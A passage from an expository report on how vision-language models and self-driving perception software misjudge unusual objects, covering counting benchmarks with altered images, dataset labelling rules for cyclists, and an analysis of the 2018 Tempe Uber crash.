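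In the patterned grids, the number of dots or tally marks in a cell grew steadily from the edge to the centre, except in one cell that broke the pattern. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Even so, 56 percent of the wrong answers gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. Some of the failures on logos and flags may likewise come from the rest of the picture and have little to do with facts learned from text.

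### A wrong count is not a wrong class

A model that says a five-legged puma has four legs has most likely recognized the puma. It is wrong about the number of legs, whereas a classifier that calls an unusual stove a hamper is wrong about the object's class. A test that asked only for the animal's name would probably not have revealed the model's error.

Vo and colleagues chose counting partly to separate these two errors. A model that gives another name to a horse with humps may not be mistaken, because the animal is arguably no longer a horse, but the number of legs in a picture cannot be disputed in this way.

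The patients with semantic dementia who drew a four-legged seal made a similar mistake because they had lost knowledge. The models have extensive knowledge of pumas and answer according to what most pumas have, so more facts about pumas would not obviously correct their mistake.

This kind of error matters for Salay and Czarnecki's proposal to check a classifier's answer with a slow reasoner. Suppose a classifier has mistaken someone walking a bicycle for a cyclist, and a vision-language model has to report whether the person's feet are on the pedals. If the model first recognizes a cyclist and then infers the position of the feet from what cyclists usually do, it will answer yes. The check would then be circular, because the evidence for the class would come from the class itself. None of the tests described here used images of people walking bicycles, so it is unknown how often this would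 happen.

Asking simpler yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures didn't help. When Vo and colleagues asked questions such as whether a five-legged puma was an animal with four legs, the models averaged 25.11 percent accuracy.

### Results from newer models

Those five models are now old. Vo and colleagues later added Grok-4, which averaged 17.71 percent, and GPT-5, which averaged 30.72 percent. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 84.72 percent of the time but animals' legs only 4.76 percent.

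In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They made 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and a copy with a different number of one part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The models chose from four answers.

On average, the models scored 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. In 77 percent of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 percent, but fell to 47.5 percent on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored 64.6 percent on the altered pictures.

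People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. These figures are a little high because the researchers took the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, which hides individual mistakes. The models answered with their reasoning mode switched off, but people also had little time to deliberate, since they saw each picture for only a few seconds.

The models wrongly gave the usual count 64 to 67 percent of the time when a part had been removed, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, and 22 to 36 percent of the time when parts had been added. Unlike an extra tail, a missing leg leaves nothing in the picture to notice. Accuracy on altered pictures also varied widely by subject. It was 20 percent for bugs and 82 percent for housing. The models may have had weaker expectations about houses because real houses have different numbers of windows.

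Larger models do not reliably do better on these images. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger open models mostly did better than smaller ones of the same family, but not in the Gemma-3 family. In the earlier test by Vo and colleagues, the version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights gave the expected wrong answer 52.56 percent of the time, and the version with 72 billion gave it 67.94 percent of the time. On *CDH-Bench* (2026), another set of paired pictures, frontier models also did much worse on images that contradict common sense, and larger models did not reliably avoid this drop.

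Some developers seem to have largely overcome the problem on the older benchmark. ByteDance claims industry-leading scores on it for its own models in *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compiles published scores, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6 percent in October 2026. That figure is secondhand, and ByteDance may have trained the model on similar pictures, since the benchmark is public. If the figure is right, though, the mean of 17.05 percent describes the models of early 2025 and is not a limit on vision-language models in general. A fair test of Seed 2.1 Pro would use newly altered objects of kinds that the benchmark doesn't contain.

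### Where the visual evidence gets lost

These errors could occur because the image encoder doesn't register the extra leg or because the language model doesn't use what the encoder registers. Vo and colleagues examined this in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers its encoder computes from pictures to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right on 95.26 percent of the test pictures. The complete model scored 49.71 percent because it answered "four" to nearly everything.

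This suggests that the information about the leg reaches the language model and is lost there. But the simple classifier had been trained on 5,598 labelled pictures of this distinction, and the complete model had not. The pictures of five-legged animals had also presumably gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier might have detected traces of the editing rather than the leg. That would be a shortcut like those learned by image classifiers trained on camera-trap pictures.

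Alzahrani and colleagues looked at attention, which sets how much each patch or word contributes to the next step of the computation. When Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly, the patches showing the altered parts received 35.2 percent more attention than when it counted incorrectly. The difference was 19.6 percent in Gemma-3-4B.

To find out whether more attention would improve the answers, they increased it artificially. A patch's share of attention is proportional to exp(z), where z is a score that the model computes. Adding log α to the score multiplies this quantity by α:

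exp(z + log α) = α × exp(z)

If the patches showing the legs receive 5 percent of the attention and α is 3, their share rises to 15 / (15 + 95), or about 14 percent. Increasing attention in this way in selected parts of 14 open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points. This gain is small, given that people had marked the right region in advance and the researchers had picked the best setting for each model. Too little attention to the parts may explain some errors, but most errors remained after this change.

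Changing the picture had a larger effect. Vo and colleagues removed the counted objects from their surroundings, for instance by cropping an animal to its legs, or redrew them in an unfamiliar setting. The last column of this table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Correct | Expected wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original surroundings | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |
| Surroundings removed | 38.14% | 35.12% | 26.74% |

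Without the familiar setting, the models gave the expected wrong answer less than half as often. Correct answers made up only about half of the difference, and other wrong numbers made up the rest. The models were also rather poor at counting, which the expected answers had hidden.

Cropping out the surroundings cannot add information, so the gain shows that the models used the full image poorly. Designers of perception systems also face a dilemma, because the tight crop that helps with a five-legged puma would cut off the edges of a van, which show that the cyclist on it is only a picture.

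Recognizing the subject in the image seems to be enough for a model to give the usual count. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in their questions with general words such as "animal", the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything in the picture except the parts to count, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. But accuracy fell by 4.49 points when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo.

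### Reasoning, warnings and pointing

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. On a subset of the questions, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40 percent as this reasoning got longer, then fell. The expected wrong answer became steadily rarer throughout, so other wrong answers must have become more common when accuracy fell. The models may also write the most about the hardest pictures, which would make accuracy fall with length even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The model o3 wrote no intermediate reasoning on 36.1 percent of the questions.

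In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, switching on the reasoning mode of four models raised their accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered helped about as much, raising the average accuracy of all 16 models from 49.5 to 53.8 percent. People's accuracy hardly changed, from 97.5 percent before the warning to 97.8 percent after it.

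Much stronger hints had very different effects on two older models. Vo and colleagues showed each model a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52 to 60.81 percent. With the same hints, o4-mini gave the expected wrong answer 13.04 percent of the time, down from 97.25 percent, but its accuracy reached only 8.30 percent.

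Models that locate each part before counting did best on legs. Moondream-2B, which is much smaller than the commercial models, can return the coordinates of every leg it finds, and the researchers counted those coordinates. This gave the right answer for 74.36 percent of the altered animals, against an average of 2.12 percent for the five large models. Two models from the Molmo family can answer with or without marking locations. They marked locations on 39 percent of questions that began "How many" and on 63 percent of those that asked them to count. Their accuracy was 29 percent with the first wording and 45 percent with the second.

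Pointing works here because the model has to get the coordinates from the picture, and memorized facts about pumas are of little use in producing them. However, pointing doesn't work for every task. Moondream-2B got none of the odd grid cells right and almost none of the game boards.

### Lionesses and three-legged cats

Five-legged pumas exist only in edited pictures, so these tests may reveal little about how models handle unusual things in real photographs. *VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) instead uses photographs of exceptions that people found on the web. It starts with general statements such as "lions have manes" and "cats have four legs", which are true even though lionesses have no manes and some cats have lost a leg. The collection has 1,601 photographs of exceptions to 296 such statements, and as many of typical members.

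Their questions separate knowledge of a category from recognition of what a particular member looks like:

| Question | Photograph | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do lions have manes? | Lion | Yes |
| Do lions have manes? | Lioness | Yes |
| Do lionesses have manes? | Lioness | No |
| Do lionesses have manes? | Lion | No |
| Does this lion have a mane? | Lion | Yes |
| Does this lion have a mane? | Lioness | No |
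| Does this lioness have a mane? | Lioness | No |

A person could answer the questions about lions or lionesses in general without seeing the photograph. But across the 11 open models that Frank and Allaway tested, accuracy on "Do lions have manes?" dropped when the photograph showed a lioness. Accuracy on "Do lionesses have manes?" also dropped, though less, when the photograph showed a lion.

On the questions about "this lion", most models did worse on the lioness than on the lion, as if they were answering from the general statement. Calling the animal a lioness in the question helped little. Four models were instead more accurate on the exceptions. Frank and Allaway suggest that these models treat the question as a sign that something about the animal is unusual.

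This second set of results may have a simpler explanation, which is that vision-language models tend to answer yes. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason. The correct answer about "this lion" is yes for the typical photograph and no for the exception, so a preference for yes would lower accuracy on exceptions even if knowledge about lions had no influence. A preference for no would instead lower accuracy on typical photographs. This explanation doesn't apply to the questions about lions in general, because their correct answer stays the same when the photograph changes.

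The better-supported finding is therefore that an image can override knowledge, the reverse of what happened with the pumas. This was also the larger effect in the study. A model that outputs "lions have no manes" when shown a lioness would be a bad source of knowledge for a slow reasoner, which needs the general fact to remain unchanged while it examines an exception.

Frank and Allaway also estimated how much the image and the words each contributed to one small model's answers. The image contributed slightly more to answers about the particular animal than to answers about the category, as it should, and rather more for exceptions than for typical members. So the model's computation was sensitive to the unusual photographs, even though its answers were often wrong.

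### When knowledge should outweigh the image

Giving the usual answer is not always a mistake. If unusual objects are rare and a model sometimes misreads a picture, an apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a tail or a shadow. Bayes' rule states how to combine the two considerations:

odds of five legs after looking = odds before looking × P(reading "five" | five legs) / P(reading "five" | four legs)

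Suppose that one in 100,000 pictures of mammals shows an animal with five legs, and that a model's first reading of the image gives "five" for 95 percent of the five-legged animals and 1 percent of the four-legged ones. When the reading is "five", the odds that the animal really has five legs are only about 1 to 1,050, so "four" is still much more likely to be correct. In a test where half of the animals have five legs, the same reading gives odds of 95 to 1 in favour of five.

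Some of the models' errors might therefore come from a policy that works well on ordinary photographs. But a warning that the pictures may be altered should greatly raise the prior odds that any given picture is, and it changed most models' answers by only a few points.

People do well without a warning, probably because they read the picture more reliably. If a closer look reduced false readings of "five" from one in a hundred to one in ten million, the odds that a reading of "five" was correct would be 95 to 1, even among ordinary photographs. A model can look more closely by, for example, locating each leg separately.

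Prior knowledge should rarely decide whether a person with a bicycle is riding it, because people walking bicycles are common. If one in ten people with a bicycle is walking it, a reading of "feet on the ground" with the same reliability as above gives odds of more than 10 to 1 that the person is not riding. A fairly rough estimate of the feet's position is enough, as long as the model bases it on the feet themselves and doesn't infer it from the presence of the bicycle.

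An unusual image does not always conflict with knowledge. A stretcher seen from below is consistent with what text says about stretchers, and some vision-language models came close to human accuracy on objects in odd poses. A flower-covered bicycle is probably more like the stretcher than the puma, and knowledge should help there because it fits what is in the image. For the person walking a bicycle, the model would first have to find the feet in the image, then use its knowledge of riding to work out what their position means.

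## Cyclists in driving datasets and road incidents

Driving datasets, which are collections of labelled pictures taken from moving cars, give some indication of how often a car's software confuses a cyclist with something else, which pictures of altered pumas and oddly turned stretchers can't. Before scoring a detector on these datasets, someone has to decide which people in the pictures count as cyclists, and that decision affects the score.

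### Who counts as a rider

In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) describe one of the more detailed sets of labelling rules. They recorded street scenes from a car in 31 cities in 12 European countries, and labellers drew boxes by hand around more than 238,000 persons in about 47,300 images. About one in twelve is a rider, and the rest are pedestrians. The labellers also recorded whether each rider was on a bicycle, buggy, motorbike, scooter, tricycle or wheelchair.

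"Rider" is therefore a much wider class than "cyclist", and the rider's own effort plays no part in it. The wheelchair user who caused trouble for Salay and Czarnecki's definition causes none here, because wheelchair users have a type of their own. So do motorcyclists, who contribute no effort at all. The rules deal with other difficult cases as follows:

| In the picture | What the labellers did |
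|---|---|
| Someone riding a bicycle | Drew one box for the rider and another for the bicycle |
| Several parked bicycles close together | Drew one group box around all of them |
| A large poster of a person, or a reflection in a shop window | Put it in a separate class for depictions and reflections |
| A person less than 20 pixels tall, or an object that might not belong to the class | Marked an "ignore region", where detections don't count as errors |
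| Someone walking a bicycle | No stated rule, but apparently labelled a pedestrian |

The last row is an inference. The person isn't riding anything, and Braun and colleagues mention pedestrians leaning on bicycles among the people their detector missed. A labeller who couldn't tell whether a distant figure was riding could also have marked an ignore region. If that happened often, the score excludes some of the hardest examples.

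Recumbents have no type of their own either. They were presumably labelled as bicycles or tricycles, so nobody can use these labels to count the recumbent riders a detector misses.

Other datasets treat cyclists differently. Caltech, for years a standard test of pedestrian detection, has no labels for cyclists or other riders. CityPersons, which adds bounding boxes to images from Cityscapes, labels about 3,500 riders, but its scoring rules always ignore them. Neither benchmark therefore measures how well a detector handles cyclists. The Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist dataset has more riders than pedestrians, about 23,400 compared with 8,900, all recorded in one city.

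### A scoring rule that forgives some confusions

Braun and colleagues measure a detector by its miss rate, the share of people it fails to find, which is 1 minus recall. Since this depends on how strict the threshold is, they set the detector to nine levels of strictness, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image, and average the nine miss rates:

average miss rate = exp[(log m₁ + log m₂ + … + log m₉) / 9]

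This is a geometric mean, and lower is better. The figures below are for people more than 40 pixels tall and less than 40 percent hidden.

The score also depends on how the test treats a detector that finds a real person but assigns the wrong class. Braun and colleagues call classes that resemble each other, such as bicycle riders and moped riders, "neighboring classes". Under their usual rule, a detector that labels a cyclist as a pedestrian gets neither credit nor a penalty in the pedestrian test. Under a stricter rule, the same label counts as a false positive. They offer both rules because only some applications need the distinction. The more lenient rule could suit a car that only has to avoid hitting anyone, but probably not one that has to predict where the person will be in two seconds.

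They trained versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, and scored each version under both rules:

| Classes in training | Pedestrians, confusions forgiven | Pedestrians, confusions counted | Riders, confusions forgiven | Riders, confusions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians only | 9.4% | 11.0% | – | – |
| Pedestrians and riders | 9.3% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
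| Pedestrians and riders, with the vehicle inside the rider's box | 9.4% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 12.2% |

Counting a confusion as a false positive raises the miss rate because the detector then needs a stricter setting to stay within the same number of false positives, and so misses more people.

Adding riders to the list of classes, the remedy for the BicycleRide example, reduced the pedestrian miss rate under the strict rule from 11.0 to 10.3 percent. But even with both classes in training, the miss rate for riders was 2 percentage points higher when confusions with pedestrians counted. These figures don't separately count confusions involving people walking bicycles.

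The third version had to draw one box around both the rider and the vehicle. It did worse on riders, although the shared box might have been expected to make the detector rely more on the bicycle. It may have done worse because a box around a person and a bicycle varies more in shape than a box around a person alone, and a badly placed box counts as a miss.

Detectors have improved since 2018. On the public leaderboard kept by TU Delft, the benchmark makers' Faster R-CNN has a miss rate of 10.1 percent, and the best entry, from March 2020, has 4.2 percent. But the scoring doesn't penalise confusion between neighbouring classes unless otherwise stated for an entry, so detectors may not have become better at telling riders from pedestrians. The newest entry dates from January 2024 and did worse than the makers' detector. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to what the software in today's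 cars can do.

### Posters, reflections and clothes

Braun and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of their best Faster R-CNN by cause. Clothes, pictures of people and reflections were among the main things it mistook for real pedestrians. The people it missed tended to be small or partly hidden. People with hidden heads were particularly difficult because the training images had few examples of them, since parked cars usually hide the legs. It also missed people in rare poses and people leaning on bicycles.

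The mix of false positives changed with the detector's setting. At a very loose setting, with six false positives per image, about 60 percent were localization errors, in which the box touched a real person but was in the wrong place, or was a second box for someone already found. At a very strict setting, with four false positives per thousand images, localization errors fell to about 40 percent, and the share of depictions and reflections rose.

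A strict setting keeps only the highest-scoring detections, and posters and reflections still get through, so they are among the detector's most confident mistakes. Developers can remove many other false positives by raising the confidence threshold, but this works badly against posters. This fits the argument that look-alikes lie inside the clusters a network learns, where a classifier assigns high confidence.

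Low resolution explains only some of the detector's false positives. At a rate of 0.3 false positives per image, about three quarters were less than 80 pixels tall, and figures that small are hard for anyone to judge. But depictions, reflections and clothes also produced high-scoring false positives above that size.

These errors may not be permanent. The detector had no training class for depictions, although labels for one existed. Braun and colleagues suggest adding that class and designing networks that make more use of the whole scene. They also found that the miss rate fell steadily as they added training pictures, and projected that doubling the training set would lower it from 9.4 to about 7.6 percent. That projection is an average over all kinds of error, and errors on posters might fall more slowly than the rest or not at all.

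In another experiment, they added errors to the training labels. Adding false pedestrian boxes at random places, one for every five real pedestrians, made no difference. But when they took the 11,000 highest-scoring false positives of a half-trained detector, one for every ten real pedestrians, and labelled them as pedestrians, the miss rate rose from 9.4 to 12.7 percent. Wrong labels on things that resemble people evidently do far more damage than wrong labels on random patches of road. If a dataset's labellers had no rule for posters and marked some of them as people, training on that dataset could have a similar effect.

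The conditions in the training images also affect detection. A detector trained only on daytime images missed 14.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 33.4 percent at night. One trained on the same amount of night-time data missed 18.6 percent at night.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) describes the car as a modified Volvo with a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

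The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal typical of its class. For example, the software would normally predict that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

Two design decisions made the software's predictions of movement depend on stable, correct labels. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it assumed that they would stay where they were. It gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the woman was about 380 feet from the nearest one. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere by using the person's measured speed, but only if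 the label stayed "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

It never gave her that label:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
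| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer past her on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency but withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over.

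When the one-second delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limit. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

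### How much of the failure was due to appearance

A person walking a bicycle looks like a cyclist, and the software labelled the person in this crash a bicycle for 2.3 of the last 2.6 seconds before impact. The records only partly support the conclusion that classification by appearance caused the crash.

The first label in the timeline came from radar and all the later ones from lidar. None came from the cameras, although the perception software combined all three kinds of sensor. In the recorded video, the woman becomes visible about 2 seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. An image classifier working from that video would have had nothing to classify for the first 3.6 seconds of the timeline. A person could see much further. When the police restaged the scene at night, the officer driving spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637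 feet away. A program that labels lidar measurements by their shape also relies on outward form, so in a wider sense this was still a failure to recognize an unusual shape, though not one in a camera image.

It is less clear why the software never settled on the label "pedestrian". NTSB explains that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This explains why the software assigned her no goal, but not obviously why it didn't label her a pedestrian, since NTSB also states that it could identify pedestrians. Elsewhere, NTSB notes that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The bicycle at her side could well have caused the error, though the published timeline doesn't show which measurements led to which label.

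According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, which correctly labelled her as a pedestrian at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact. The software also predicted that she would cross the car's path, and it would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Uber ran this test itself, six months after the crash, and its engineers could have adjusted the software with this case in mind. Still, the result suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to identify her and that the original failure lay in how the software used it.

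The new version also kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The replay therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from better labels and how much from better prediction.

A rough calculation shows that software could have predicted the woman would be in front of the car just by extending her movement across the road, whether it labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or nothing. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before the impact and was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before it. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so she was crossing at about 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk.

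The software also had enough time to act on such a prediction. When the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was moving at about 19.9 metres per second and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 50 metres away. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of at least v²/2d, which here is 19.9²/100, or about 4 metres per second squared. The software was allowed to brake at up to 7. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which would have raised the required deceleration somewhat, but probably not beyond 7.

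When the software finally detected the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left and needed to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, which was over the software's limit. The car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, not counting the time for the brakes to take hold. Full braking would therefore have come close to preventing the collision and would at least have greatly reduced the speed of impact.

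Tests of the Volvo's own emergency braking system support the same conclusion. The system could detect pedestrians and cyclists but was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars would probably have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software registered an emergency. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Where it avoided her, slowing down gave her time to get out of the way.

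The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that for most of its approach. But Thatcham Research, a British organization that tests cars, got a similar result on a closed course with a real car of the same model and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

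Wrong and changing labels were therefore one of several factors in the crash, and others did not depend on them. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the woman's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. It also found that Uber hadn't adequately managed the risk from the software's limitations, including its failure to classify the woman and predict her path.

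The crash shows that using knowledge to correct appearance can also cause errors. The software relied on simple rules: vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes, and pedestrians cross at crosswalks. These rules are usually right, but here they helped produce the wrong answer, because a woman pushing a bicycle across the road fit neither. A vision-language model makes much the same mistake when it counts four legs on a five-legged puma, though that rule concerns the number of parts rather than movement. The woman's actual movement was better evidence than either rule, but the software discarded it each time her label changed.

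### People on the side of a bus

News stories in early 2026 described the opposite error, braking for someone who isn't there. According to Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*, a driverless car made an emergency stop because its software mistook the actors in a life-size film advertisement on a bus for people in the road. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* gives the same account and adds that no injuries were reported.

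Both accounts go back to *The Telegraph*'s report of a story told by one person, John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the British government on automated vehicles. He told it at the Science Media Centre in London and didn't say when it happened or whose car it was. Despite its headline, the Guessing Headlights article states that he never mentioned Waymo. The connection to Waymo seems to rest on timing, since the company was about to start trials of its robotaxis in London.

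The advertisement was for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a film released in 2015. Buses don't usually carry advertisements for old films, so the event may well have happened around then, when the company now called Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project. If so, the story is about ten years old and has little bearing on current cars. Neither account includes a reply from a company or any mention of which sensors the car had.

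Guessing Headlights also speculates that regulators caused the error by demanding so much caution around school buses that engineers made the software brake too readily. It offers no evidence for this. If the incident dates from 2015, the explanation can't be right, because the complaints about school buses came a decade later.

The error is plausible because it closely resembles the one with the cyclists pictured on a van, and because Braun and colleagues found in a controlled test that depictions of people are among a detector's most confident mistakes. Their results are much better evidence of the problem than the bus story, which adds only that such a mistake may once have made a car stop.

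### Counting errors that leave no record

Official investigations of newer cars have mostly concerned other failures. Highways Magazine reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed one investigation of Waymo after the company issued two recalls to improve how its cars perceive and respond to objects. One recall updated the software of 672 cars after an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in May 2024. The company also improved how its cars detect and avoid barriers. Two other investigations, both about children's safety, were still open at the time of the report. One began after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus that was flashing its red lights.

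A utility pole is an ordinary-looking object, and a school bus with flashing lights is designed to be easy to recognize. If a car hits the pole or passes the bus, the outcome alone doesn't show whether its software failed to detect the object or detected it and then planned badly, as partly happened in the Tempe crash.

Incident reports also can't show how often such errors happen, because they cover only a few of the errors and don't count the occasions on which one could have occurred. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch of road during one day in June 2018, though NTSB thought that a nearby concert had raised the numbers. But nobody recorded how many people had pushed a bicycle across the road in front of one of Uber's cars, or what labels the software gave them.

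The operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Most of these encounters ended without incident, but the software could still have labeled a pedestrian as a vehicle if the car passed at a safe distance or the operator braked first. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents, including 33 in which another vehicle hit the test car, but that count wouldn't include wrong labels that did no harm.

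Missed people are harder to notice than false detections. If a car brakes hard for a poster, everyone on board notices and may remember it for years. If it fails to recognize a person at the roadside, it drives on, and unless that person steps out, the mistake appears only in the car's log. Once developers had a rule for labeling people who walk their bicycles, they could measure how often this happens by having people label a random sample of logs, including those from uneventful trips, and comparing their labels with the software's.

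## Adding knowledge of parts, function and attributes

Once developers know which cyclists their software misclassifies, they can consider what knowledge to add. Seven kinds could help with the six cyclist cases.

| Kind of knowledge | A question it could answer | Cases it could decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and their arrangement | Is a person sitting on a wheeled thing with feet on pedals? | Recumbent, walked bicycle | The picture on a vehicle, which has the right parts in the right places |
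| Function | Could someone ride this and drive it by pedalling? | Recumbent, flower-covered bicycle | The walked bicycle, which someone could still ride |
| Attributes | Is there a motor? Are both feet on the ground? | Recumbent, flower-covered bicycle, walked bicycle | The picture on a vehicle |
| Depth and size | Is this a solid thing as big as a cyclist? | Picture on a vehicle | The recumbent, which is as solid as its look-alikes |
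| Motion | Do the legs turn pedals or take steps? | Walked bicycle, picture on a vehicle | Anyone who is standing still |
| Surroundings | Does the edge of a van door frame the cyclist? | Picture on a vehicle | The recumbent, which uses the same roads as other cycles |
| Whether it is a depiction | Is this a thing or a picture of one? | Picture on a vehicle | All the others |

These entries are inferences from the definition of a cyclist, not test results. The ordinary cyclist is missing because appearance is enough to recognize one. The BicycleRide example is missing because *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* doesn't explain what separates a BicycleRide from a cyclist. Until someone explains the difference, knowledge isn't enough to decide the case.

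Parts, function and attributes concern the object itself, so a single picture often contains some evidence of them.

### What a laboratory robot was missing

Chiatti, Motta and Daga (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Visual Intelligence in Service Robotics*, studied the mistakes of HanS, a robot that patrols a laboratory looking for fire hazards and other dangers. Its image network had to name objects from 25 classes and got 272 of 861 wrong. For each mistake, the researchers judged what knowledge would have identified the right object or ruled out the wrong one. Some of their results, converted from percentages, are:

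| Knowledge | Mistakes it might have prevented, out of 272 |
|---|---|
| Relative size | 200 |
| Position relative to other objects | 179 |
| Whether and how things move | 159 |
| Visible parts | 135 |
| The words on signs and labels | 82 |
| Typical uses | 25 |

The numbers overlap because several kinds of knowledge could have prevented the same mistake. For example, knowledge of parts would have helped with the laboratory's doors. The network classified more than a fifth of them as rubbish bins, although they had handles and glass panels.

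Knowledge of how objects are typically used seems to matter little, but only 38 of the 295 test images showed a person handling something, and this knowledge would have helped with 22 of those. For example, if someone leans over a desk, holds a mouse and stares at an unidentified object, the object is probably a monitor. A cyclist is always using a bicycle, so road scenes with cyclists resemble those 38 images more than the rest.

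These counts are best read as upper limits. They assume the robot could reliably measure an object's size or find a door handle, but its network couldn't even reliably tell bottles from radiators. A better image network might also have avoided many of the mistakes without added knowledge.

### Testing what a thing could be used for

Recognition by function is older than today's image networks. Stark and Bowyer's 1991 system recognized chairs by testing whether an object's three-dimensional shape could serve as a seat, without a stored model of what a chair looks like. It searched for a roughly level surface of the right size at a suitable height, then checked that there was room for a body above it and that the object would not tip over.

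A chair shaped like a hand can pass these tests, but so can a sturdy crate. Malt and Johnson found that people don't classify artifacts by function alone, so a purely functional test will probably always misclassify some objects in this way.

A similar test for pedal cycles might require a seat, wheels that carry the rider's weight, and pedals within reach of a seated rider's feet. Suppose that the pedal axle of an ordinary bicycle is 20 centimetres in front of the saddle and 68 below it, while that of a recumbent is 70 centimetres in front of the seat and 12 above it. The distances from seat to axle are then:

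ordinary bicycle: √(20² + 68²) = 70.9 cm

recumbent: √(70² + 12²) = 71.0 cm

An upright bicycle and a recumbent both pass the functional test because the same legs fit both. The direction from seat to axle differs by about 83 degrees, which accounts for much of the difference between their outlines. A functional test can ignore this difference even if it was designed without examples of recumbents.

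The test is less useful for a person walking a bicycle. The bicycle passes because someone could still ride it. The program would have to check whether the saddle supports the person's body and whether the person's feet are on the pedals. This is also difficult, because a cyclist waiting at a red light usually has one foot on the ground, and from the side, the hips of someone walking next to a bicycle may overlap the saddle in the image.

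The 1991 system relied on knowledge, not on training with labelled pictures of chairs. But it also depended on a description of the object's shape that a camera on a moving car can't easily provide. A single photograph shows only one side of the object and contains no direct measurements of distance.

### Connecting parts with their uses

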